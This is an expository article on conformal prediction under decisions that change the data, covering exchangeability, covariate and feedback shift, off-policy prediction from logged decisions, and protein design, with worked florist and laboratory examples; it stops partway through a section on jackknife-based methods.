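# Conformal prediction methods for decisions that change the data

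## What a conformal guarantee promises, and how an agent's choices break it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a margin of error to a predictive model's output. For a case whose outcome is still unknown, it returns a prediction set (a range or list of possible outcomes) and guarantees that the set contains the true outcome with a probability the user picks beforehand, say 80%, called the coverage. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s on. Much of its appeal is that it works with any model, however poor, and any number of data points.

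It does require that past cases and the new case be alike, in a sense defined below. This is often approximately true for a model that only predicts, but it can fail when the system also acts. A program that proposes molecules for a laboratory to test, or a robot that picks its own path through a crowd, produces the data on which its next prediction depends. Whenever it changes how it acts, the new cases differ from those in its records.

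### From nine past errors to a margin

A florist who delivers by van wants to tell customers when to expect their flowers. She can use split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives a short recipe for it. She first fits a model on some of her past deliveries, using any rule that predicts the arrival time from the hour, address and route. She then takes deliveries not used for fitting, the calibration data, and gives each one a score that grows with the model's error, in this case the gap in minutes between predicted and actual arrival. She needs separate deliveries because a model follows its own training data too closely, which makes its errors there too small. She sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position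 ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as her threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up and α is the rate of missed coverage she accepts. The prediction set for a new delivery contains every arrival time whose score would not exceed the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration deliveries were off by 1, 2, 3, ..., 9 minutes, and she accepts one miss in five, so α = 0.2. Then (9+1) × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth score, 8 minutes. If the model predicts three o'clock, she promises the flowers between 2:52 and 3:08.

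The proof is a counting argument. If all ten deliveries are alike, the error of the tenth, new delivery is equally likely to take any of the ten places when sorted with the other nine. An error of 7.5 minutes would rank eighth, inside the margin, and an error of 8.5 would rank ninth, outside it. The new error is within the eighth-smallest calibration score exactly when it ranks among the lowest eight of ten, which has probability 8/10. With n scores and a threshold in position k, the same count gives k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because k was rounded up. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, also show that without ties between scores, coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

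The "+1" counts the new case's own place in the ranking, and it matters when there are few data. Had the florist asked for 95% coverage, the position would have been ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but she has only nine scores, so the only set with a guarantee would include every possible time. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A bad model has large errors, so its sets are wide and possibly useless, but they still have the guaranteed coverage.

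### Averages, and the assumption behind them

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over draws of both the calibration data and the test case. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) states that the probability is not conditional on the calibration scores the user happened to get or on the new case.

The florist's threshold depends on which nine deliveries she used for calibration, and so does the share of future deliveries it covers. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this share follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(8, 2). Even with nine scores its mean is 0.8, as promised, but its standard deviation is about 0.12, and roughly one calibration set in five gives a true coverage below 70%. With 999 calibration deliveries, the standard deviation falls to about 0.013.

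The guarantee also averages over new cases. Suppose the van takes the ring road for three-quarters of deliveries and the back streets for the rest, and that a margin of eight minutes covers 90% of ring-road deliveries and 50% of back-street deliveries. The average coverage is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. An 80% guarantee therefore holds, even though the florist can expect to break its promise on half of the back-street deliveries. With two routes and plenty of data, the florist could calibrate each route separately. When inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee useful coverage for every exact input without further assumptions.

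The condition that "all ten deliveries are alike" is formally called exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the data is the same in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeable data points may also depend on one another, as draws without replacement from a fixed pile do. If the florist's ten deliveries are exchangeable, a stranger who received them in shuffled order could not pick out the new one better than by chance.

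### Four ways to lose exchangeability

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe an agent as a decision-maker that observes a context, takes an action, and then observes a reward and a loss. For the florist, the context is the hour and the address, and the action is the route. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context, such as taking the ring road three times in four. The action space is the set of actions available to a policy. The florist has two routes to choose from, while a program that designs proteins may choose among all sequences of a given length. The loss measures how far an action violates a constraint. It can be 1 for a delivery outside the promised window and 0 otherwise, or it can be graded. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected loss at or below a risk tolerance, again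 written α.

Before looking at any calibration deliveries, the florist now decides to reverse her habits and, from Monday, send the van by the back streets three times in four. The distribution of arrival times for a given hour, address and route stays the same, and only the mix of inputs changes, which is called covariate shift. Her eight-minute margin still covers 90% of deliveries on the other route and 50% on the back streets, so overall coverage falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, while she goes on promising 80%. The old average hid the low coverage on the back streets, which most deliveries now use. She can correct for the shift because she knows both policies and can weight each past delivery by how much more likely the new policy makes it than the old one did.

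More probably, she would have looked at the records first. If the van had caught green lights on the back streets during those nine deliveries, she would have switched to them; if it had got stuck behind a dustcart, she would have stayed on the ring road. The route of the tenth delivery then depends on the first nine deliveries, which did not depend on it. This is called feedback covariate shift. It is harder to handle than a change to a policy fixed in advance, because the new policy depends on the random calibration data, and nine different deliveries could have led her to choose a different policy.

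If the florist reviews the routes every evening, each delivery depends on all the deliveries before it, so the order of the data carries information. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) call this multistep feedback covariate shift. They give active learning, in which a model picks the data it will learn from, as a standard example, and warn that such shifts can accumulate until ordinary methods for estimating uncertainty break down. For instance, after two bad runs through the back streets, the florist may stop going there and never collect the deliveries that would have shown the bad runs to be a fluke.

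So far the roads have stayed the same, but residents may tire of the van and get the council to lay speed humps, or rival shops may copy the route and clog it. Then the arrival time for the same hour, address and route has a new distribution, and her old back-street deliveries no longer represent it, however she weights them. The 2024 paper by Prinster and colleagues assumes, in all its practical cases, that the distribution of the outcome given the input stays the same. *Conformal Policy Control* likewise assumes, in a footnote, that the environment is stationary. The guarantees depend heavily on this assumption. An agent can compute exactly how a new policy would redistribute its own actions, but it seldom knows how anyone else will react to them. This problem arises quickly in groups of agents. In the setting of *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026),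 updating the agents' safety margins changes their control policies, which may change the distribution of future prediction errors, so a guarantee calibrated before the update may no longer hold.

To try to notice all this, the florist could compute a conformal p-value for each new delivery, which is the share of scores, its own included, that are at least as large as its own. With her nine calibration scores, an error of 7.5 minutes gives 3/10. Under exchangeability, and with ties broken at random, these p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a lopsided record is evidence that something has changed. But an even record does not rule out a change. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs an abrupt and drastic change in the data that leaves the p-values perfectly even, so no test that relies on them can detect it. Coverage also survives in that example, because a set misses only when the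 p-value is α or less. The construction is deliberate and does not show how often such changes occur, but it does show that good coverage does not prove the data are still exchangeable.

### Describing a policy and choosing one

The florist might use her records to decide how wide a delivery window to promise if the van takes the back streets three times in four. In that case her routing policy is already settled. She might also use the records to choose the policy, by checking which of several routing plans keeps late deliveries under 20%. Prinster and colleagues call the first use of conformal methods "descriptive" and the second "prescriptive", and point out that guarantees for the first do not carry over to the second. Estimating the risk of every plan and taking the boldest one that still looks safe favours plans whose risk the data happen to understate.

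Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse, a name introduced by Smith and Winkler in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). Suppose each plan k has a true risk R(k) and an estimate of it that is right on average. The smallest estimate is then, on average, no higher than the lowest true risk among the plans, and the plan she picks has a true risk at least that high. So the estimate for the plan she picks is on average too low, or at best right, even though no single estimate is biased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality for decisions that minimise an estimated cost.

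If three plans are equally good and their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the best-looking estimate is too favorable by 0.85 standard errors on average. If all three plans really make 20% of deliveries late and each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the plan that looks best to the florist will have an estimated late rate of about 16% on average, but a true rate of 20%. The bias shrinks as the true values move apart, because chance is then less likely to determine which plan looks best, but it shrinks more slowly than first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error in the original paper, raising the average bias from 0.22 to 0.54 standard errors when the true values are one standard error apart. Estimates based on the same deliveries tend to err together, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove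 it.

An agent can choose the best option and still misjudge its value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value from regret, which is the gap between the winner's true value and that of the best option. A limit on risk concerns the first gap. If the florist's three plans are equally good, her regret is zero whichever one she picks, but she is still wrong about the lateness. The same bias can arise with a single candidate if it is accepted only when its estimate passes a threshold. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies language-model systems that propose changes and keep those that measure well. It works through a single change that makes things worse by one unit, measured with noise of the same size. The measurement is unbiased overall, but when it is positive and the change passes, it is too high by about 1.53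 units on average.

Conformal thresholds have the same problem when the data used to set them also inform another choice. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, consider a user who calibrates several models on the same held-out data and keeps the one with the narrowest prediction sets. They quote an earlier bound in which the possible loss of coverage grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the square root of n, the number of calibration points. With 1,000 calibration points and a target of 80%, the bound guarantees about 75% coverage for ten candidates and just over 70% for a million. The actual loss may be smaller. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that a user who relaxes the target error rate α after seeing that the sets are too wide also loses the ordinary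 guarantee.

The florist can split her records, using one half to choose and the other to calibrate. For a choice between models, this restores the guarantee but leaves less data for each task. Liang and colleagues propose a method that avoids the split. For a choice between policies, splitting isn't enough, because her choice also changes which deliveries she will make next. Given the first half of her records, the new policy counts as fixed in advance, so feedback covariate shift reduces to ordinary covariate shift, but she must still reweight the second half. If she reviews her routes every evening, she needs unused records each time.

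## Logged decisions: predicting outcomes under a new policy

Hospitals and recommendation services may have a log of past decisions and want to predict what would happen under a different policy, without the expense or risk of trying it. A florist has the same problem if her van has taken the back streets for 25% of deliveries and she decides, before looking at her delivery records, that it will take them for 40% from Monday. She still wants to promise an arrival window that is right 80% of the time, but all her records come from the old policy.

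She fixed the plan without looking at the calibration deliveries, so she faces an ordinary covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) presents a correction for such a shift, called weighted conformal prediction. The method keeps the old scores but weights each one in proportion to the likelihood ratio of its input, the probability of that input under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. If the calibration deliveries had shaped the plan, she would have to calculate the weights differently.

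### Weights and the weighted quantile

The mix of hours and addresses stays the same, so the florist's ratio depends only on the route. It is 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for a back-street delivery and 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for one by the ring road. She will divide every weight by the total, so only their relative sizes matter and she can use 2 and 1.

Suppose the six deliveries with errors of 1 to 6 minutes went by the ring road, the three with errors of 7, 8 and 9 minutes went by the back streets, and the next delivery will also take the back streets. Each calibration delivery gets the share

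p_i = w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + ... + w(X_n) + w(x)),

where w is the likelihood ratio, X_i is the input of calibration delivery i and x is the input of the new one. The new delivery gets a share too, with w(x) on top. Here the weights add up to 6 + 6 + 2 = 14. The threshold is the weighted quantile, meaning the smallest score at which the running total of shares reaches 1−α. At 8 minutes the total is 10/14 = 0.714, which falls short of 0.8. At 9 minutes it is 12/14 = 0.857, so the threshold rises from 8 to 9.

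The proof is again a counting argument, but with unequal chances. If all ten deliveries, including the new one with its actual arrival time, are written on undated slips of paper, then under exchangeability each slip has a 1/10 chance of being the new delivery. The new plan favours the back streets, so a back-street slip is twice as likely as a ring-road slip to be the new one, with a chance of 2/14 against 1/14. The new error therefore lies at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1−α.

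This argument relies on a property that Tibshirani and colleagues call weighted exchangeability. Data points are weighted exchangeable if their joint density is a product of weight functions, one for each point, times a function that doesn't depend on the order of the points. Independent draws from different distributions have this property, with likelihood ratios as the weight functions, as long as the new distribution only produces inputs that the old one could also have produced. For example, if the florist's van has never used a certain bridge, she can't learn how long it takes to cross by reweighting her records.

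The new delivery needs its own weight because it is one of the ten slips. She doesn't know its score, so she enters it as infinite. This is harmless because raising a score that is already above the threshold doesn't move the threshold. If she left the new delivery out of the total, the shares would reach 10/12 = 0.833 at 8 minutes, and she would wrongly keep her old margin.

### When the window becomes infinite

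Now suppose the plan also sends the van along the canal much more often than before, so that a canal delivery has weight 4, and that none of the nine calibration deliveries went that way. For a new canal delivery the weights add up to 16, and the nine calibration deliveries account for only 12/16 = 0.75 of that. Because this is below 0.8, no finite score is large enough, and the only window with a guarantee contains every possible arrival time.

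The prediction set is finite exactly when the new case's share of the total weight is at most α. The calibration weights must therefore add up to at least four times the new case's weight when α = 0.2, and at least nineteen times when α = 0.05. The florist's calibration weights add up to 12, but they need to reach 16 for α = 0.2. Four more ring-road deliveries, two more by the back streets, or one more along the canal would be enough.

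Moderate policy changes can cause this too. Under the earlier plan that reversed her habits, a back-street delivery weighs nine times as much as a ring-road one. Her nine scores would then hold only 33/42 = 0.786 of the total weight, so every back-street delivery, three-quarters of all deliveries under that plan, would get an infinite window. One more back-street record would have made the window finite.

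An infinite set means that the log holds too little evidence about cases of that kind. The florist can collect more of them, choose a plan closer to the old one, or accept one miss in four, in which case 9 minutes is enough. Lowering the weight from 4 to 2 would also produce a finite window, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

Infinite sets also raise average coverage, because they always contain the outcome. If a tenth of the sets are infinite, the others need to cover only 88.9% of their cases for an average of 90%, so a coverage figure is hard to judge without knowing the share of infinite sets. With weights, coverage can also exceed the target by more than the usual limit of 1/(n+1), because a single score can carry a large share of the weight and push the running total well past 1−α.

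### How many data points are left

Weighting makes a calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb estimates its effective sample size as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the florist's plan this gives (6×1 + 3×2)² / (6×1² + 3×2²) = 144/18 = 8, so her nine deliveries count as about eight. Under the reversed plan they count as 33²/249, or about 4.4. A high effective sample size doesn't rule out infinite prediction sets, because the formula uses only the calibration weights. It gives 8 for both the back-street delivery, which has a nine-minute margin, and the canal delivery, which has an infinite one.

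Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and drew a shifted test set from the remaining half by favouring certain values of two of the five inputs. The target coverage was 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, although it varied more from split to split. When they ran the ordinary method without a shift on a calibration set reduced to the effective sample size, its coverage varied almost exactly as much, which supports the rule of thumb.

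They also estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and using its odds as the ratio. Average coverage was 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests, though the forests sometimes produced much longer intervals. The test was easy for logistic regression because the shift had exactly the form that this model assumes and there were only five inputs. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the ratio, which is often high-dimensional, must be known exactly or well approximated for coverage to be correct. A system that records the probability of each action it takes can compute the ratio between its old and new policies without estimating anything.

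### Promising a window before the route is known

So far the florist has known the route when she quoted the window. Suppose she has to quote it when the customer orders, before anyone picks the route. She then knows only the context, which is the hour and address. The distribution of contexts is the same as before, but the distribution of arrival times for a given context is different, because the new policy mixes the two routes in new proportions. The shift is no longer a covariate shift, even though the roads haven't changed.

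Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, built a method for this case. A contextual bandit is a decision problem made up of separate single steps, in which an action doesn't influence the next context. "Off-policy" means that the data come from a different policy than the one under study. Their method treats the change of policy as a shift in the joint distribution of context x and outcome y, and weights each logged case by

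w(x, y) = Σ_a P(y|x, a) π_new(a|x) / Σ_a P(y|x, a) π_old(a|x),

with integrals in place of sums when actions are continuous, such as doses of a drug.

Suppose that at a given hour and address, the trip takes half an hour with probability 0.1 by the ring road and 0.4 by the back streets. The probability of a half-hour trip is 0.75×0.1 + 0.25×0.4 = 0.175 under the old policy and 0.6×0.1 + 0.4×0.4 = 0.22 under the new one, so the weight is 0.22/0.175, or about 1.26. It lies between the two route ratios of 0.8 and 1.6 because a half-hour trip could have gone by either route, though it probably went by the back streets. In general, w(x, y) is the average of the action ratios, weighted by how likely each action is given the outcome.

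Taufiq and colleagues estimate the ratio by fitting a model of the outcome given context and action on a held-out part of the log. If the old policy wasn't recorded, they fit a model of it on the same data. They then draw actions from both policies and average the outcome model's densities over each policy's draws. The weight of a new case depends on its unknown outcome, so they try a grid of candidate outcomes, compute a threshold for each, and keep the candidates whose scores don't exceed their thresholds.

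With the exact ratio, the set covers the outcome under the new policy with probability at least 1−α for any number of calibration points. With an estimated ratio, the bound falls to 1−α−Δ, where Δ is half the average absolute error of the estimate under the old policy. Nobody can compute Δ from the log because it depends on the true ratio. If the old policy is known and the outcome model's densities are everywhere within a factor Γ of the truth, then Δ is at most Γ²−1. In the worst case, even a model within 5% everywhere could lower coverage by about ten percentage points, though coverage in the experiments was much better.

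In the first, the context was a single number and there were four actions. The new policy took a favoured action with probability up to 0.7, while the old policy took it with probability 0.1. The target coverage was 90%, and there were 1,000 training points and 5,000 calibration points.

| Method | Coverage, same policy | Coverage, largest shift | Average length, largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
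| Weighted conformal, estimated ratio | 90% | 91% | 9.97 |
| Weighted conformal, true ratio | 90% | 90% | 9.59 |
| Ordinary conformal, ignoring the shift | 90% | 85% | 9.00 |
| Quantiles of draws from the outcome model | 90% | 87% | 8.33 |
| Importance-weighted quantiles, same interval for every context | 89% | 94% | 43.12 |
| One interval per action, then their union | 96% | 96% | 11.40 |

The fourth row matters most for the argument. It uses the same fitted outcome model as the first row but takes the interval directly from that model, so the model's errors carry over to the interval. The conformal method uses the model only to compute the ratio, where an error common to the numerator and denominator cancels.

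Ignoring the shift can also raise coverage. Taufiq and colleagues also used a Microsoft data set of websites scored from 0 to 4 for relevance, with policies that recommend one of five sites to a user. As the new policy moved away from the old one, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction rose from 91% to 96%, while that of their method stayed between 89% and 91%. Coverage again varied widely between groups. In a further test it was 89.6% overall, but 95.0% for sites with a relevance of 4, which made up most of the data, and 52.6% for those with a relevance of 1. Calibrating separately for each relevance score raised coverage to between 96.4% and 100% for scores of 0 to 3, lowered it to 92.8% for a score of 4, and raised overall coverage to 94.1%.

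The method performed less well when the policies had little in common. In an experiment with continuous actions that had a standard deviation of 1, the new policy added a constant c to the old policy's average action. At c = 2, ordinary conformal prediction covered 60% of outcomes. Using the true ratio raised coverage to 96%, with intervals more than one and a half times as long as without a shift. At c = 2 and 2.5, Taufiq and colleagues report large errors in the estimated ratio and coverage below the target. The effective sample size suggests why. The average squared weight here is e^(c²/2), so 5,000 calibration points are equivalent to about 680 at c = 2 and 220 at c = 2.5. That is enough to estimate a quantile, but the ratio is then largest for outcomes that rarely appear in the training data, where the outcome model has to extrapolate.

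### Selecting records instead of modelling outcomes

Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-policy Prediction*, avoid needing an outcome model by selecting a subset of the log that looks as if the new policy had produced it. Keeping the cases where the logged action matches one drawn from the new policy gives such a subset only if the new policy is deterministic or the old one chose uniformly at random. Suppose the florist draws a route from the new plan for each old delivery and keeps the delivery if the two routes match. She keeps ring-road deliveries in proportion to 0.75×0.6 = 0.45 and back-street ones in proportion to 0.25×0.4 = 0.10, so 82% of her subset went by the ring road instead of the 60% that the new plan would send that way.

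Zhang and colleagues instead draw actions from an auxiliary policy, whose probabilities are proportional to the new policy's divided by the old policy's. For the florist, these ratios are 0.8 for the ring road and 1.6 for the back streets, so she draws the ring road a third of the time and the back streets two-thirds. She keeps each delivery whose logged route matches the draw. This leaves 0.75×1/3 = 0.25 of the log as ring-road deliveries and 0.25×2/3 = 0.167 as back-street ones, which is the 60:40 mix she wants. If the policies vary with the context, deliveries in some contexts are kept more often than in others, and weighted conformal prediction corrects for that. The weights depend only on the two policies, so if the old policy is known, as it is in a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the outcome model is poor.

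They compared the two approaches in the four-action setting that Taufiq and colleagues used. When the outcome model was wrong, the ratio-based method lost its coverage, while theirs kept it. In a similar simulation of their own, they made the model wrong by adding random noise to the true distribution. These comparisons therefore show that the weakness exists, but not how much it matters when the model is carefully fitted. They also tested their method on data from a short-video platform that had randomised whether users saw a pop-up recommending the search function. Four versions of the method covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of users' later search counts, against a target of 90%.

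One drawback of this method is that the florist throws away 58% of her log. A variant avoids this by keeping every record and weighting it by its chance of selection. The method also needs a finite list of actions, while the ratio-based method can handle continuous actions.

*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) removes that restriction with rejection sampling, which keeps each record with probability equal to its action ratio divided by the largest ratio possible. The florist would keep every back-street delivery and half of the ring-road ones, or 62.5% of the log. She would need no further weights because the mix of contexts stays the same. However, a single extreme ratio makes the method discard most of the log. If some rare action is 50 times as likely under the new policy, she keeps only 2% of her records.

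Their guarantee is also stronger because it limits the chance that this particular log yields a threshold with too little coverage, while a marginal guarantee only holds on average over logs. To have 90% confidence that coverage is at least 80%, the florist needs at least 11 selected deliveries for calibration, since 0.8¹¹ is about 0.086, which is below the allowed 0.1, and 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.107. With exactly 11, she must use the largest error as her threshold.

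All these methods assume that the log records everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If the driver took the back streets whenever he saw a jam on the ring road, and the log omits the traffic, then the back-street records over-represent days with heavy traffic, and neither weighting nor selection will correct that bias. An automated policy that acts only on logged inputs avoids this problem, but people often act on information that isn't logged.

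Longer chains of decisions are harder. Zhang and colleagues extend their selection to several stages, but a record is usable only if its action matches at every stage, so the number of usable records falls exponentially with the number of stages. At the florist's rate of about 42% per stage, five stages would leave about 25 of 2,000 records. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) extends the approach to decisions that continue without a fixed end, but its off-policy version has to estimate the old policy, a density ratio and the distribution of long-run rewards.

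## Protein design: one round in which the model picks the test points

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose sequence determines properties such as how brightly it glows or how tightly it binds to a target. Protein engineers call the property they want to improve the protein's fitness. Measuring fitness takes slow, expensive laboratory work, so an engineer may measure a few hundred sequences, train a model on them, and use the model to propose new sequences with higher predicted fitness. Before paying to make one of them, she would like an interval for its fitness.

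The methods for logged decisions assume that nobody looked at the calibration data before choosing the new policy. In protein design, however, the measured proteins determine which sequences the model scores highly, and so which ones the engineer tests next. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term feedback covariate shift for such cases and extended conformal prediction to them.

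In their definition, the engineer first draws n training proteins independently from one distribution and measures them. These data determine a new distribution over sequences, the design distribution. She then draws a protein from the design distribution, and its fitness depends on its sequence in the same way as for the training proteins. The design distribution may depend on the data in any way, even abruptly, as long as the order of the measurements doesn't matter. It must produce only sequences that could have appeared in the training data.

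### Why one set of weights is not enough

The proof for ordinary covariate shift imagined the data points on undated slips of paper and worked out how likely each slip was to be the new one. A single likelihood ratio function was enough because the new distribution was the same whichever slip was new. That is no longer true here. If another protein had been the designed one, the engineer would have trained her model on a different set of slips and drawn from a different design distribution. Each slip therefore needs a ratio of its own,

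w(x_i; D_−i) = p_design(x_i; D_−i) / p_train(x_i),

where D_−i contains all the slips except slip i. The chance that slip i is the designed protein is its ratio divided by the sum of all n+1 ratios. The engineer doesn't know the fitness of the protein she designed, although it belongs to every D_−i except the one that leaves it out. She has to try out possible values.

Suppose a laboratory can make only two variants, A and B, which are equally common in its training data. It has measured fitness values of 6 and 8 for A, and 5 and 7 for B. It predicts that each variant's fitness will be the average of its measurements, which is 7 for A and 6 for B. Its design rule is to make the variant with the higher average with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The laboratory makes an A and wants a prediction set for its fitness with 60% coverage. It must decide whether the set should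 include 2.

Each protein's error is the distance between its fitness and the average fitness of the other proteins of its variant. If the new A has a fitness of 2, its error is 5, and the other four errors are 1, 4, 2 and 2. Ordinary weights, computed once from the four measurements, give each A nine times the weight of a B. The total weight is 3×9 + 2×1 = 29, and the four measured proteins account for 20 of it, or 69%. The running total of weights, taken from the smallest error up, reaches 60% before it gets to the new protein, so the laboratory rejects the value 2.

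If the A measured at 8 had been the designed protein, the laboratory would have trained on As at 6 and 2, which average 4, so it would have favoured B and made an A with probability only 0.1. The probability is also 0.1 for the A measured at 6. Leaving out the B measured at 5 puts B ahead, so the probability of making a B is 0.9. Leaving out the B measured at 7 puts A ahead and lowers that probability to 0.1. In units of 0.1, the four measured proteins have weights of 1, 1, 9 and 1, and the new one has a weight of 9. The measured proteins now have 12/21, or 57%, of the total weight, and the value 2 stays in the set.

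A value of 12 is as far above the prediction as 2 is below it, but the laboratory rejects 12 with either set of weights. The laboratory chose A because of A's high readings, and a third reading below the prediction is more consistent with that choice than one equally far above it. The accepted values also need not form a single interval. In this example, the set includes 2 and 7 but not 4.5.

### Trying out every value

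Fannjiang and colleagues' full procedure for one designed protein is as follows.

1. Choose a fine grid of candidate fitness values that spans everything the measurement could plausibly return.
2. Take a candidate value y and add the designed protein to the data as if its measured fitness were y.
3. Leave out each of the n+1 proteins in turn and refit the model on the rest. Record the model's error on the protein left out, and that protein's likelihood ratio under the design distribution that the refitted model would have produced.
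4. Divide the ratios by their sum and find the weighted quantile of the errors at level 1−α.
5. Keep y if the designed protein's error is no larger than this quantile. Then go on to the next candidate.

Apart from the rounding caused by the grid, the values she keeps include the true fitness with probability at least 1−α, for any model and any number of training proteins. Her method is a weighted form of full conformal prediction, which uses every measurement both to fit the model and to calibrate it.

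Done naively, this method takes n+1 fits for each candidate value y. With 96 training proteins and a grid from 0 to 2.2 in steps of 0.02, a single designed protein needs 97 × 111 = 10,767 fits. Two kinds of model reduce the number to n+1. In ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, the prediction for a left-out protein is a straight-line function of y, so the engineer can compute the slope and intercept once and use them for every candidate value. Gaussian process regression, which also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, has the same property, and its estimated uncertainty doesn't depend on y. Even then, she must normalise a separate design distribution for each left-out protein and candidate value, either by summing over every possible sequence or by approximating the sum with random sampling.

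The engineer must also know or estimate both distributions in the ratio. She often knows the training distribution, because laboratories commonly create training sequences by making random substitutions in a natural protein or by choosing the amino acid at each position with known probabilities. She knows the design distribution if she samples from an explicit formula. If the design procedure instead modifies a starting sequence step by step, she can run it many times and estimate the distribution from its output.

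If she has plenty of data, splitting them is much simpler. She trains a single model on one part and computes the weighted quantile from the other. There is only an ordinary covariate shift between that second part and the designed proteins, as there was with the second half of the florist's records. However, the model is trained on fewer proteins, which matters most when she has only a hundred or so.

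### Tests on fluorescent proteins

Checking coverage requires knowing the true fitness of every protein the model might design, so Fannjiang and colleagues used data on two fluorescent proteins that differ at thirteen positions. Earlier researchers had measured all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of these differences at a red and a blue wavelength. In each trial, Fannjiang and colleagues drew 96, 192 or 384 training proteins uniformly at random and fitted a ridge regression with terms for each position and each pair of positions. They then drew one designed protein with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted fitness). They added simulated measurement noise to all the readings.

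The parameter λ sets how aggressive the design is. At λ = 0 every sequence is equally likely to be chosen. A protein whose predicted fitness is 0.5 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at λ = 2 and about 20 times as likely at λ = 6. For blue fluorescence, many designed proteins reached a fitness of around 1.5 once λ was 4 or more, while most training proteins were below 0.5.

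The target coverage was 90%, and each setting had 2,000 trials. Coverage on the blue data stayed close to the target and was highest, at 92.4%, with 96 training proteins and λ = 6. The intervals became narrower with more training data and wider with more aggressive design. With 96 proteins at λ = 4, and with 96 or 192 at λ = 6, many intervals contained the data set's entire range of fitness, from 0.09 to 1.61, which made them useless for deciding what to make, though still valid.

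When Fannjiang and colleagues ran the same test with ordinary weights, computed once from the training data, the intervals were often wider than necessary. Coverage therefore did not fall short in this test, even though ordinary weights lack the guarantee. However, the two-variant example shows that ordinary weights can also exclude values that the full method keeps. The two methods agreed more closely with more data, a lower λ, simpler features or stronger shrinkage, all of which make the design distribution less sensitive to a single measurement. An engineer with a stable model could use ordinary weights as an approximation that needs less computation.

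These coverage figures are averages over training sets, and a laboratory with only one training set may get coverage well below 90%. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) examines this problem for ordinary covariate shift and finds in a simulation that weighting makes extreme coverage values more common.

### How aggressive should the design be?

Average predicted fitness keeps rising with λ, so an engineer needs the intervals to see a reason to limit λ. Fannjiang and colleagues counted how often an interval lay entirely above the true fitness of mKate2, one of the two parent proteins. For blue fluorescence, this became more frequent up to λ = 6. For red fluorescence, it became less frequent beyond λ = 2 because the intervals widened faster than the predictions rose.

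They found a similar limit in a much larger data set on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genetic material into cells. Fitness here meant how well a variant of the virus's protein shell packages its genetic material. They trained a neural network on about 7.5 million measured sequences that varied at seven positions, and used the split method with 10,000 calibration sequences. They also randomised the edges of the prediction sets so that coverage would be exactly 90%, not just at least 90%.

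Over 500 trials, measured coverage was very close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. Between λ = 1 and λ = 4, the predicted fitness rose while the average set size hardly grew, and almost no sets were infinite. From λ = 5 on, both the average set size and the share of infinite sets increased, and at λ = 7 more than 17% of designed sequences had an infinite set. Even ten thousand calibration points did not prevent infinite sets with such aggressive design. Fannjiang and colleagues conclude that a λ of 4 or 5 might be an acceptable compromise.

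### Fewer refits without splitting the data

Ridge regression makes the full method computationally feasible, but an engineer may want to train a neural network on only a few hundred measurements. Refitting the network thousands of times is impractical, and splitting the data would leave too few proteins for training. In *JAWS-X*, Prinster, Saria and Liu (2023) propose a compromise based on the jackknife+, which leaves out one data point at a time and doesn't need candidate values.

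For each measured protein j, the engineer fits a model on all the others, records its absolute error on protein j, and uses the same model to predict the designed protein. She subtracts the error from the prediction to get a lower end and adds it to get an upper end. Her interval runs from the weighted α-quantile of the n lower ends to the weighted (1−α)-quantile of the n upper ends. The weight of protein j is proportional to the product of two likelihood ratios, one for protein j and one for the designed protein. Both ratios use the design distribution that the model fitted without protein j would have produced. As before, part of the weight goes to infinity, here to −∞ for the lower ends and +∞ for the upper ends.

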